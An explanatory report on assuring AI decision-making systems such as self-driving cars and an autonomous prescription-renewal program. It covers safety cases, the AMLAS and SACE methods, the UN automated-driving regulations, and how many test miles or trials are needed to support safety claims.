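# Assuring AI systems that decide, and fitting law written for human decision-makers to them

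## What is AI assurance, and why does the law expect a human?

AI assurance is the gathering and judging of evidence about an AI system, so that a person making a decision about it has justified confidence in a stated claim. That person may be a regulator considering whether to approve a self-driving car, or a hospital manager choosing software. The claim may be as narrow as "this car can drive itself on this motorway in dry weather". Engineers have done this kind of work on aircraft and brakes for decades. Assurance is now a legal matter too, because AI systems drive cars, renew prescriptions and settle claims, and legislators wrote the rules for those jobs with people in mind. A traffic code sets duties for a driver, and a medical statute gives doctors the power to prescribe.

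A hypothetical chain of clinics installs a program that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets. The patient answers a dozen questions on a phone, and the program reads the patient's record, then either renews the prescription for three months or passes the case to a doctor. No doctor looks at the renewals, so the program is a nonhuman decision-maker, an AI system whose output takes effect without a person making the decision.

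### The basic terms

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, defines assurance as a compelling case for the trustworthiness of a system or algorithm. Such a case does not guarantee that the system is trustworthy, and it should contain evidence against the system as well as for it. Dstl adds that testers who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough. In large projects the evidence usually goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

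Assurance normally involves three parties. One is responsible for the thing being examined, a second examines it against agreed criteria, and a third relies on the conclusion. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), borrows this arrangement from financial auditing. Here the software company makes the claim, a reviewer tests it and the clinics rely on the result. A reviewer is a person or body outside the development team that judges the evidence, such as a regulator, an approval authority or an independent assessor. The clinics need a reviewer because they lack the information and expertise to check the company's claims themselves. Patients get hurt if the clinics trust a bad program, and wait for appointments they did not need if the clinics distrust a good one.

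Verification means checking that the program meets its specification or, in Dstl's shorthand, that the team built the thing right. If the specification requires a refusal whenever the last blood-pressure reading is more than six months old, a tester can feed in a thousand records with old readings and count the refusals. Validation means checking that the specification serves the real need, or that the team built the right thing. Some common blood-pressure drugs can harm an unborn child. If the specification doesn't include a question about pregnancy, the program can follow it perfectly and still renew one of these drugs for a pregnant patient.

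Both checks are harder for AI than for older software. With a conventional program, a reviewer can trace the written requirements from the general purpose down to particular lines of code. An AI system learns much of its behaviour from training data, and Dstl points out that this data serves as a partial and imprecise statement of the requirements. If the clinics' past renewals contain doctors' bad habits, the program may learn them, and a reviewer will not find them in the specification.

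The program's operating conditions are the places, users, inputs and tasks it is meant to work for. They might be limited to adults under 70, on a stable dose of one of three named drugs, at clinics that use one record system. Engineers who work on automated driving call these conditions the "operational design domain". Residual risk is the risk that remains once every safeguard is in place. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose, and the program may refuse doubtful cases, but some patients will still forget to mention that their kidneys have begun to fail.

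### Why the use matters as much as the model

If the software company advertises its model as 99.9 per cent accurate, that figure describes how one model did on one set of test cases. Dstl's guide says that testing gives confidence in a specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and that a change to any of them calls for new tests. The data would change, for example, if a second clinic chain stored doses in a different format or had older patients. Patients may also discover that answering "no" to every question about side effects gets them their tablets sooner, which would leave the program with worse information than it had in the trial, even though the code is the same.

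"Works as intended" is therefore a claim about a system in a particular use, and regulators already treat it as one. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), whether software counts as a medical device under European device law depends on its intended purpose. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, applied the same reasoning in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). If an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, can operate only below 30 miles per hour, it should be assessed at those speeds. NHTSA also considered requiring such a car to be unable to drive itself any faster.

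*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law uses the maker's stated purpose to distinguish software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives one. That purpose can mislead, because the software's real influence depends on how clinicians behave around it. Reviewers do not always test for this influence. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that most of the devices work alongside a human, but only 56 had been tested with a human operator.

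### How exposure changes the confidence needed

Dstl describes risk as a combination of the likelihood of a failure and its consequences. Exposure is separate and depends on how many systems are in use and for how long.

Suppose the program makes one harmful renewal in every 100,000, and a clinic handles 200 renewals a week. A ten-week trial at one clinic produces 2,000 renewals, so the expected number of harmful ones is 0.02. Five years of use in 1,000 clinics produces 52 million renewals, of which about 520 are harmful, although the danger to any one patient on any one day is the same as in the trial.

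The consequences of misjudging the error rate grow with the scale of deployment. If the true rate is ten times worse, at one in 10,000, the single clinic can still expect only 0.2 harmful renewals during the trial, and has about a four-in-five chance of seeing none. The thousand clinics would see about 5,200. A trial with no harmful renewals is therefore decent evidence for running another small trial but very poor evidence for a national launch. Dstl draws the same contrast between transatlantic airliners, which fly in large numbers for years and need a great deal of assurance, and a handful of systems that operate briefly and may need less.

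A decision-maker can therefore reduce the risk itself or limit exposure to it by licensing fewer copies for a shorter time. Exposure also has different effects with software than with people, because every copy of a program shares the same fault, while individual doctors make different mistakes. In 2021, Dstl said it was still an unanswered question how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk.

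### Law for things and law for persons

The law controls danger in two broad ways. For things, such as lifts, an agency sets a standard of design or performance, somebody inspects or tests the product, and an authority can keep it off the market, order a recall, or take it out of service if it is faulty. For people, such as doctors, the state licenses those who have shown competence, places duties of care on them, requires some of them to give reasons for their decisions, and punishes those who fall short, for example through a disciplinary panel.

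American road law divides responsibility for vehicles and drivers between the federal government and the states. According to Mobility Engineering's *Automated Driving*, the federal agency NHTSA regulates the design, construction and performance of vehicles, while the states handle driver training and licensing, traffic law, insurance and liability. A self-driving car is a vehicle that also does the driving, which blurs this division, as ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, observes. It is unclear whether NHTSA should test the driving or the state should license the car. In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA accepted that software could count as a car's driver under federal standards, but the states have far more rules. In *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles*, Hubbard and Starger found more than 40,000 state laws that are unclear or ineffective for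 such cars because they assume a human at the wheel.

There is a similar gap in the law for the renewal program. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) quotes draft guidance from January 2025 in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, described AI-enabled devices as relying on a human to interpret their output and make the clinical decision. Under device law, a clinician was thus expected to be responsible for the decision, and under prescribing law that clinician is expected to hold a licence. A program that prescribes alone meets neither expectation, though a US bill would let an AI system "qualify as a practitioner" if a state or the FDA authorised it.

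Rules written for people depend on more than words like "doctor" or "driver". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation assumes people who can foresee the risks of their work, control them, and explain what went wrong afterwards. An autonomous system breaks this assumption because the user sets the goal and the system picks the means. Knowledge is also split along the supply chain. The company that built the renewal program knows where the model tends to fail but not which patients will use it, while the clinic knows the patients but not these weaknesses. Reed and colleagues allow that someone could still be responsible, since a court could treat the program as a tool, or by analogy as an agent, that the clinic chose to use. The difficulty, they argue, is that liability for tools and agents usually depends on what the clinic could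 have foreseen.

Dropping the rules for persons and regulating the program purely as a product also has drawbacks. According to *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), product safety law presumes a clear chain of control from manufacturer to product, which weakens when a system goes on learning after sale. Kaminski, in the law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), objects that regulation before harm occurs tends to fix a technology so that people can keep using it, without addressing whether they should use it at all, and that it typically does not compensate the injured. She also argues in its favour that someone harmed by an AI system may find it very hard to prove what caused the harm, and that a lawsuit over a complex system is expensive. Checking before release seems clearly worthwhile for a program that repeats one mistake across a thousand clinics, but it does not help a patient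 whom the mistake has already reached. That patient still needs the law of persons, or something that serves the same purpose.

### Who reviews, and when

For products, the main choice is between approval before sale and certification by the maker. Cars are regulated both ways. Under the United Nations system, which many countries outside the United States follow, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the maker sells it. In the United States, *49 USC 30115* requires the manufacturer to certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and forbids the certificate if the manufacturer, taking reasonable care, would have reason to know that it is false or misleading. The federal regulator, NHTSA, issues no approvals or approval stickers, but it has run its own compliance tests since 1968 and can order recalls, including for faulty software. The American Automotive Policy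 Council, a trade body for US carmakers, calls the American method "trust-but verify" and the UN method "verify-but-trust". It defends the American method as leaving makers free to innovate in their testing. Carmakers can be expected to favor that freedom, though the threat of a recall does give them reason to test with a margin.

Britain has chosen to approve self-driving cars before they go on the road. Reed and colleagues say the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for the vehicles and their operators and, in effect, a driving test for the vehicles. Aviation authorities likewise certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

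Medical devices also face review before sale, at a depth that varies with the risk. *Mapping the regulatory landscape for artificial intelligence in health* (2024) lists three FDA routes:

- premarket approval, the strictest, for high-risk devices;
- the "de novo" route, for devices of low or moderate risk;
- the 510(k) route, for devices substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, which does not require a clinical evaluation.

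The radiology review found that 97 per cent of AI devices had come through the 510(k) route. FDA clearance can therefore mean that a device resembles an earlier one, with no independent clinical data on its performance or safety. The renewal program would struggle to take this route because, according to *The Clinician's Veto*, the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service by mid-2026. In the European Union, software that informs treatment starts in a middle risk class and moves up if an error could cause serious harm or death. Devices in these classes are assessed before sale by a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a national government.

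Rules in finance and public administration focus more on the organisation using an AI system than on the product. Reed and colleagues note that British financial regulation explicitly makes individuals in the firm responsible, through a regime for senior managers. The firm has to identify the risks of its technology, put safeguards in place and monitor them. Canada requires government departments to fill in a questionnaire that scores the impact of an automated decision system. CDEI counted 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. The questionnaire imposes some discipline, but it is not an independent review because departments score their own systems.

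### Why a duty needs a test

A legal duty can bind a machine in practice only if somebody can test whether the machine complies. American vehicle law makes this explicit by requiring each federal standard to be objective. NHTSA's 2020 framework cites a federal appeals court's interpretation of "objective", which requires that compliance be objectively measurable and that the measurement be repeatable. A stopping distance easily meets this requirement, but "drive with reasonable care" does not, at least until someone has specified the situations to test, what to measure in each, and the pass mark.

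Rules for people contain many duties like the second. A licensing board can tell a doctor to use professional judgement, and other doctors can say afterwards whether she did. The makers of the renewal program cannot build to that instruction as it stands, and a reviewer cannot test against it, but both can work with "refuse if the last reading is more than six months old". A table in *AV Compliance Is Still a State by State Slog for Now*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, lists more than twenty US states that require an automated vehicle to be capable of obeying the state's traffic laws. Some of those laws, such as speed limits, are easier to build to and test against than others. CDEI makes the same point about fairness, which no mathematical proof can guarantee.

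A measurable standard can still be a bad one. NHTSA once set heavy-truck stopping distances that forced the industry to design new brakes and, in effect, to add antilock devices. The devices proved unreliable, some trucks lost their brakes entirely, and a court struck down the requirements as neither reasonable nor practicable. NHTSA cites the episode as a reason for waiting until a technology is mature.

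A legal duty also still applies when the official test cannot be run. In a December 2020 notice, NHTSA restated its position that manufacturers may certify vehicles even if its own test procedures cannot be carried out on them. Without those tests, though, the agency loses its usual way of catching a false certificate.

The federal government has not yet written tests for driving itself. In its entry in the Office of Management and Budget's rulemaking agenda, NHTSA concedes that there is no uniform way to assess the safety of automated vehicles on US roads. It scheduled a first request for comment for October 2026 to identify driving competencies and "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests for them. In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New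 National AV Strategy*. Until those exist, a carmaker can certify that a self-driving car meets every applicable federal standard without certifying how well it drives.

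## What do expert reviewers examine?

Reviewers of aircraft software had an established method for judging programs long before anyone needed to judge how well a program drives. Their method shows what a thorough check can look like and why a system that learns from examples needs a different kind of check.

### Tracing requirements to code

Aircraft makers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that industry committees in the United States and Europe published in 2011. It has five levels, based on how badly a software failure would affect the aircraft, and requires more work for the more serious levels. Engineers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. They record the links in both directions, so a reviewer can also start from a line of code and find the requirement that explains it.

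Engineers base the tests on the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests run. For software whose failure could cause a major but not catastrophic problem, the tests must run every statement at least once. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a rule that allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground, the engine is idling and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a single condition false. If some code never runs, the engineers have missed a test, left out a requirement or written unneeded code, and they have to find out which.

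The same measurement is close to useless for a neural network. The network's code mostly multiplies and adds, passing an image through millions of adjustable numbers called weights, so processing a single photograph of an empty car park runs nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, which a training procedure sets from example images, and no engineer can identify which weights are there because of a requirement about children.

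The requirement is incomplete too. If it is "detect pedestrians", nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. Anyone who could would program the rule directly instead of using a network. The training images may not settle whether a toddler on a scooter or a man carrying a mattress counts.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers of the most critical conventional systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Showing this by testing would take too many trials to be practical, so the engineers rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding currently infeasible for machine learning. They would place little trust in the learned part and surround it with simpler systems that catch its errors. They contrast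 this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters try to assure the learned part itself through careful training and examination.

In a car, a guard meant to protect pedestrians has to detect them, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is difficult without machine learning. A reviewer therefore wants evidence about both the learned component and everything around it, and a way to combine the two.

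### Claims, evidence and doubts

Expert reviewers examine a safety case, which developers put together. It starts with a main claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets". The developers specify which streets, weather and software version the claim covers, and define "acceptably safe". In the argument, they break the main claim into smaller ones and give a reason to think that the smaller claims together establish it. They support these with evidence such as test reports, design analyses and records from the road.

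In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026) give a reusable pattern for the top of such a case. They start from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and divide it into a claim about safety inside the operating conditions and another about safety outside them. This division depends on how well the boundary is defined, so they require a separate argument, with its own evidence, that the definition is adequate. They require the same for the list of hazards, because the system could still be unsafe if a hazard is missing from the list.

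Reviewers mainly look for doubts that could defeat the argument. Suppose the claim is that a car detects pedestrians at night, and the evidence is a report of 5,000 successful night tests. A video of the car missing someone at night would contradict the claim directly. A mismatch between the test conditions and the roads the car will use is easier to overlook. If the testers photographed all their pedestrians under street lamps but the car will use unlit roads, the report doesn't support the claim, even if every figure in it is correct.

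Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts defeaters, and their method, Assurance 2.0, is built around them. Developers and reviewers record each defeater in the safety case beside the part it challenges, and someone investigates it. The investigation may refute the doubt or confirm it, in which case the team must change the system or narrow the claim. If the team can neither fully refute the doubt nor fully resolve it through such changes, it records a residual doubt and explains why the remaining risk is tolerable. The aim is a case so thoroughly examined that no credible new information would overturn the decision. That standard is demanding, and someone still has to judge when to stop searching for doubts.

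The method also requires more than a passed test. It measures the strength of evidence by how much likelier the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose 95% of detectors that are sound would pass a daylight test, but so would 80% of those that are unsound. A pass then multiplies the odds that a detector is sound by only about 1.2. If 90% of sound detectors but only 10% of unsound ones would pass a test at dusk, a pass multiplies the odds by nine. A few results from dusk may therefore be stronger evidence than many from daylight.

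Writing doubts down lets an outsider see which ones the developers considered and how they answered them. It does not guarantee that anyone will raise the right doubts, a limitation that critics of safety cases have stressed.

### From the component to the whole system

For learned components, the York group has a separate method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). In each of its six stages, the developers produce both the engineering work and the part of the safety case that justifies it.

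1. **Scoping.** System engineers give the machine-learning team a safety requirement for the component, with a description of the system and the environment it will work in.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns this into measurable requirements for performance, and for robustness when conditions such as the light change.
3. **Data.** The team specifies what data it needs, collects the data and justifies any gaps.
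4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, choose one and record why they chose it.
5. **Verification.** People with some independence from the developers test the model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test it on the real hardware, and decide how the system will notice and survive the model's mistakes.

AMLAS depends on the requirement that the system engineers supply in the first stage. If that requirement is wrong, the machine-learning team can do all six stages well and still deliver a dangerous component. Hawkins and colleagues address this larger problem in SACE, which covers the whole autonomous system and uses AMLAS for its learned parts. The group first issued SACE in 2022. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the final stage, on verification.

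SACE has eight stages. Developers define the operating conditions, identify hazardous scenarios, and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave to keep those scenarios from causing harm. They derive safety requirements from the concept, justify the design, and look for failures that the design could introduce. They show that the system stays safe when it leaves its operating conditions, and finally verify that it meets its requirements. Developers repeat the stages because a design decision may reveal a hazard they missed at the start.

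Much of the difficulty lies in defining the operating conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "walls" among the things it will meet. Some sensors, such as lidar (laser scanners), can fail to detect a translucent wall, so the designers have to list materials as well. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they have to list "children" and "adults" separately. But adding detail multiplies the number of combinations. Ten features with four possible values each already give more than a million, and a city street has far more than ten features. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no one can list every scenario on such a street. The analysis will always miss some scenarios that fall within the operating conditions, so a self-driving car also has to cope safely with events its designers did not foresee.

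Leaving the operating conditions is a separate hazard. For example, a car that its developers have shown to be safe only in dry weather may encounter snow. The developers must show that the car can recognise the change, that any handover to a person works, and that the car can keep the risk low if no one takes over.

A review of the whole system also covers failures in which no component is faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many accidents come from unexpected interactions among components that all work as specified, often because the engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied a hazard analysis with a wider boundary to a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs and found hazards that no one had recognised.

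Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to development and leave the management of safety in daily operation to others. They also assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", so a team can follow SACE closely and still need a regulator, or the public, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A pedestrian detector, from hazard to doubt

In SACE, a hazardous scenario combines an operating scenario, the state of the environment and a decision by the system. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car travels at up to 50 kilometres per hour in a town and finds pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. The car approaches a crossing without traffic lights. It is dusk, the road is wet, and a child is standing on the kerb beside a parked van. The car decides to keep its speed.

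The safety requirement is that the car must stop before the crossing whenever someone is on it or about to step onto it. To work out what the detector must do, the engineers start at the crossing and calculate backwards. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers 13.9 metres a second. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 19 metres. It travels another 7 metres in the half second that the computer and brakes need to respond, so it must detect the child while it is still at least 26 metres away. If the camera can make out a child from 40 metres, that leaves 14 metres in which to detect her. The car covers that distance in one second, so at ten images a second the detector has ten chances.

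Suppose the car brakes once the detector has found a person in at least five of those ten images. The team might then require the detector to find a person in 90 per cent of images. If each image were an independent trial, the chance of it detecting the person in fewer than five of the ten would be about 1.5 in 10,000.

A reviewer should reject this requirement. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a child in one will probably miss her in the next. In the extreme case, out of every ten children, it detects nine in all their images and misses the tenth in all of hers. The detector then meets the 90 per cent requirement exactly, but the car fails to brake for one child in ten.

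A better requirement covers the car's whole approach to the crossing. In all but one approach in 10,000, the detector must find the person in at least five images before the car is 26 metres from the crossing. It must do so in any light and weather within the operating conditions, and for people of any age or posture. The figure of one in 10,000 is a judgement about tolerable risk, and the reviewer should ask who made it.

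Reviewers next examine the data. Under AMLAS, the team sets requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant images come from the same kind of camera at the same height, on streets like those the car will use. Complete data include children, wheelchair users and people with umbrellas, at all distances up to 40 metres, by day and at dusk, in the dry and in the rain. Accurate data have correct labels. If a labeller missed a child behind a van, training will push the network towards missing such children too. Balanced data include enough rare cases, because these can be the dangerous ones. Children at dusk may be 1 per cent of the people on the street, but the team needs them in far more than 1 per cent of its images. The team also sets aside some data for verification and keeps them hidden from the developers.

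Suppose the verification team then reports these results:

| People at the crossing | Approaches tested | Approaches with too few detections |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, daylight | 14,000 | 0 |
| Adults, dusk or dark | 4,500 | 0 |
| Children, daylight | 1,300 | 0 |
| Children, dusk or dark | 200 | 2 |
| All | 20,000 | 2 |

Overall, the detector failed in two of 20,000 approaches, which is exactly the permitted rate. But both failures were among the 200 approaches involving children at dusk, a hundred times the permitted rate. The requirement applied to people of any age in any light, so the detector did not meet it. The detector had no failures in 1,300 approaches involving children in daylight, but that is too few to establish a rate of one in 10,000.

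The team can collect more images of children at dusk and train the network again. It then needs fresh verification data, because the developers have now learned from the old set. The team can also limit the car to 30 kilometres per hour. At that speed the car needs only 11 metres to respond and stop, so the detector has about three and a half seconds instead of one. The extra time will help if the detector recognises the child once she appears larger in the image, but much less if it cannot recognise a child in a dark coat at any distance.

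The engineers could add a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby favour, such as a radar system that brakes for any object in the car's path without having to identify it. But a child on the kerb is not in the car's path yet, and by the time she steps out the car may be too close to stop. The guard reduces the harm from a missed detection, but the car still needs to detect the child before she steps out.

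One doubt should remain in the safety case, because the table covers only the groups that the team thought of. Nobody tested the detector on a person crawling after a dropped phone or a child in a cardboard robot costume, and even perfect results for the listed groups would not show how it would treat them. A reviewer can ask how the team searched for unusual cases, what the car does when the detector is uncertain, and how quickly the company would make a correction after a near miss on the road.

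### The UN rules on automated driving

The new United Nations rules on automated driving turn this kind of review into a legal procedure. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle standards, adopted them in June 2026 in two versions because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members, including the United States, agree on a common text and then use their own national procedures.

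UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date of entry into force about a month after the June vote, but the legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives a later one for Regulation No. 185. Countries in the 1958 treaty have six months from the notice to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the Regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it yet.

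The responsible committee established the Global Technical Regulation at the June 2026 session, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. The regulation has no single compliance date for manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of the text into its own law, and to notify the forum if it finds that it cannot. In the United States, NHTSA opened a consultation in July 2026 on updated voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. Comments are due by July 2027, so American manufacturers have no duty under the text for now.

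#### What the authority receives

The manufacturer has to show the authority how the company operates as well as what it has built. It needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records it uses to find and control risks over the whole life of the driving system. UN News reports that this management system must be audited. An auditor might ask who can delay a software release because of the pedestrian detector's results for children at dusk, and whether anyone ever has.

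The manufacturer also submits a safety case for the driving system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the case shows that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and supports this with simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. The rules hold the system to the standard of a competent human driver but contain few fixed tests for it. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum, in remarks reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reports from the road than on strict tests with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, draws the same contrast.

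Expert reviewers examine a safety case because a manufacturer could tune its car to a fixed course of twenty scenarios, though such a course would be easy to administer. However, two competent authorities could read the same safety case and disagree, which would be harder if they were measuring a stopping distance.

The rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. A manufacturer can simulate a million crossings overnight, but the results are of little use if virtual children are easier to detect than real ones. One way to check a simulator is to stage the same approach in it and on a track, then compare where the detector first finds the dummy and where the car stops. If the results match in daylight but differ at dusk, the authority has reason to accept the daylight simulations and reject the dusk ones. The European Union's own 2022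 approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, already include criteria for judging results from virtual tests.

After approval, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles in use and report on their performance. Each vehicle must also carry a device that stores safety-relevant data. If a car brakes late for a child in a robot costume, the record can show whether the detector missed her or the planning software failed to respond to a correct detection.

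#### What the authority may demand

An authority that only read the manufacturer's file would depend on the manufacturer's choice of tests. The Regulation therefore provides for confirmatory tests, in which an assessor checks some of the claims. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed an explanation in April 2026 of how to choose these tests. The choice would depend on the driving feature, its operating conditions and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor could also consider particular safety claims. Some tests could be virtual, provided they stay within what the simulator can credibly do.

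SAE, the engineers' association that defined the widely used levels of driving automation, proposed going further. Its wording, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would let an authority name situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and request more evidence about them, under protocols agreed with the manufacturer. The assessor could also vary the tests to check whether the manufacturer's results were representative. With powers like these, a reviewer could ask for 2,000 more approaches with children at dusk, and could vary the tests by moving the parked van.

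Both are proposals to clarify the rules. The forum is also preparing a guidance document on what evidence manufacturers should provide and how authorities should interpret the requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, some weeks after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. The first authorities to receive applications may therefore have to work from a draft.

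At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the Regulation's provision on the competence of authorities covers those that merely receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom answered that it covers only those that grant one, as GlobalAutoRegs records. That reading spares small countries from building an expert staff, but a weak review in one country can then let a car onto the roads of many others.

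#### Gaps in the first version

Regulators were already listing problems by the autumn of 2026. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An authority can still ask about a requirement that lacks an assessment provision, but the manufacturer has no agreed way to show that it complies. Another British paper considers approving a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell it to several carmakers without repeating the whole assessment. The drawbacks of separate approval include unclear legal responsibility and the risk that companies will withhold information from each other.

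Japan has raised a problem with "end-to-end" systems, used in some newer cars, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the street to deciding how to drive. Such a car may have no separate pedestrian detector for a reviewer to hold to a requirement like the one about five images in ten. The reviewer can still test whether the car stops for the child, but if it doesn't, will find it harder to learn why. The Japanese paper lists the same concern, along with the difficulty of reproducing a failure and finding its cause after an accident. Japan proposes that regulators first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

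## How is performance measured before and after release?

When reviewers cannot find out why a system fails, they depend more on knowing how often it fails. Common failures can be counted in trials, but for rare ones, such as deaths, the number of trials needed soon exceeds what any developer can run before release.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a car has a probability r of failing in any given mile, and what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − r)ⁿ. A developer who wants to claim that the true rate is below r must drive far enough that a car as bad as r would probably have failed by then. For a confidence level C, the chance that such a car gets through without failing must be no more than 1 − C:

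(1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − C

When r is small, the logarithm of 1 − r is very close to −r, so the number of failure-free miles is

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the developer needs about 3/r miles. The formula also applies to scans and prescriptions. To show that the renewal program makes fewer than one harmful renewal in 100,000, the company needs 300,000 renewals with no harm. A single clinic handling 200 renewals a week would take 29 years to reach that number.

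In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which covers 21.9 million miles a year. The table uses their human rates and fleet, and adds an event that happens once per million miles for comparison.

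| Event | Rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed (95% confidence) | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Event once per million miles | 100 | 3 million | 50 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

A developer can thus test for ordinary crashes in a few weeks, but would need more than a decade to test for deaths.

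The 95 per cent means that a car exactly as deadly as the human average would have had only a 5 per cent chance of passing, not that a car which passes is 95 per cent likely to be safe. A car with a tenth of the human death rate can still fail, because it has about a one-in-four chance of being in a fatal crash within 275 million miles. After one death, the developer needs about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

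Passing also shows only that the car is no worse than the average driver. Safer cars take longer to measure, so to show that a car has less than half the human death rate, the developer needs 550 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and be involved in about 96 deaths, to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent. Their 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

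All these figures depend on the car staying the same. Suppose a company's fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks. Each version drives 24 million miles. If nobody dies, that supports a claim of fewer than 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than eleven times the human rate. The company can combine the miles from all its versions, but the result is an average over software that is mostly no longer in use. Much of the old record is probably still relevant if the latest change affected only how the car pulls over for passengers, but much less of it is if the company retrained the network that detects pedestrians. Either way, someone has to justify counting the old miles, and driving more miles cannot provide that justification.

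### Scenarios, simulation and staged release

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can drive far less if they stage the dangerous encounters. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles of city driving. If the car hits the child in fewer than one in 1,000 of these encounters, it will hit a child this way less than once in 100 million miles. By the formula, 3,000 staged encounters without a collision would support that claim, whereas ordinary driving would take 300 million miles.

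The saving depends on two assumptions that the test cannot check. The first is that the figure of one encounter per 100,000 miles is right. The second is that the staged encounters vary as much as real ones do, since 3,000 runs with the same dummy at the same speed are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The calculation also covers only this scenario, so the total risk still includes every scenario that nobody listed.

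A scenario test with a pass mark also fits the American requirement that vehicle standards be objective. But a manufacturer whose car stops for the test dummy still won't know how often the car will stop for children.

Simulation makes it easy to run the encounter 3 million times instead of 3,000, but the extra runs don't correct errors in the simulator, such as virtual children who are easier to detect than real ones. Besides comparing the simulator with a test track, engineers can use it to forecast how often the cars will brake hard over the fleet's next million miles. If the forecast is 120 times, an actual count of 118 should raise confidence in the simulator, while a count of 300 would mean the model is missing something. Even a good forecast of hard braking is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate about collisions, which happen in more extreme conditions.

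Real crashes are a useful source of test scenarios. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Each of these crashes provides far more evidence than an ordinary mile, but a collection of human crashes doesn't include any that only a machine might cause.

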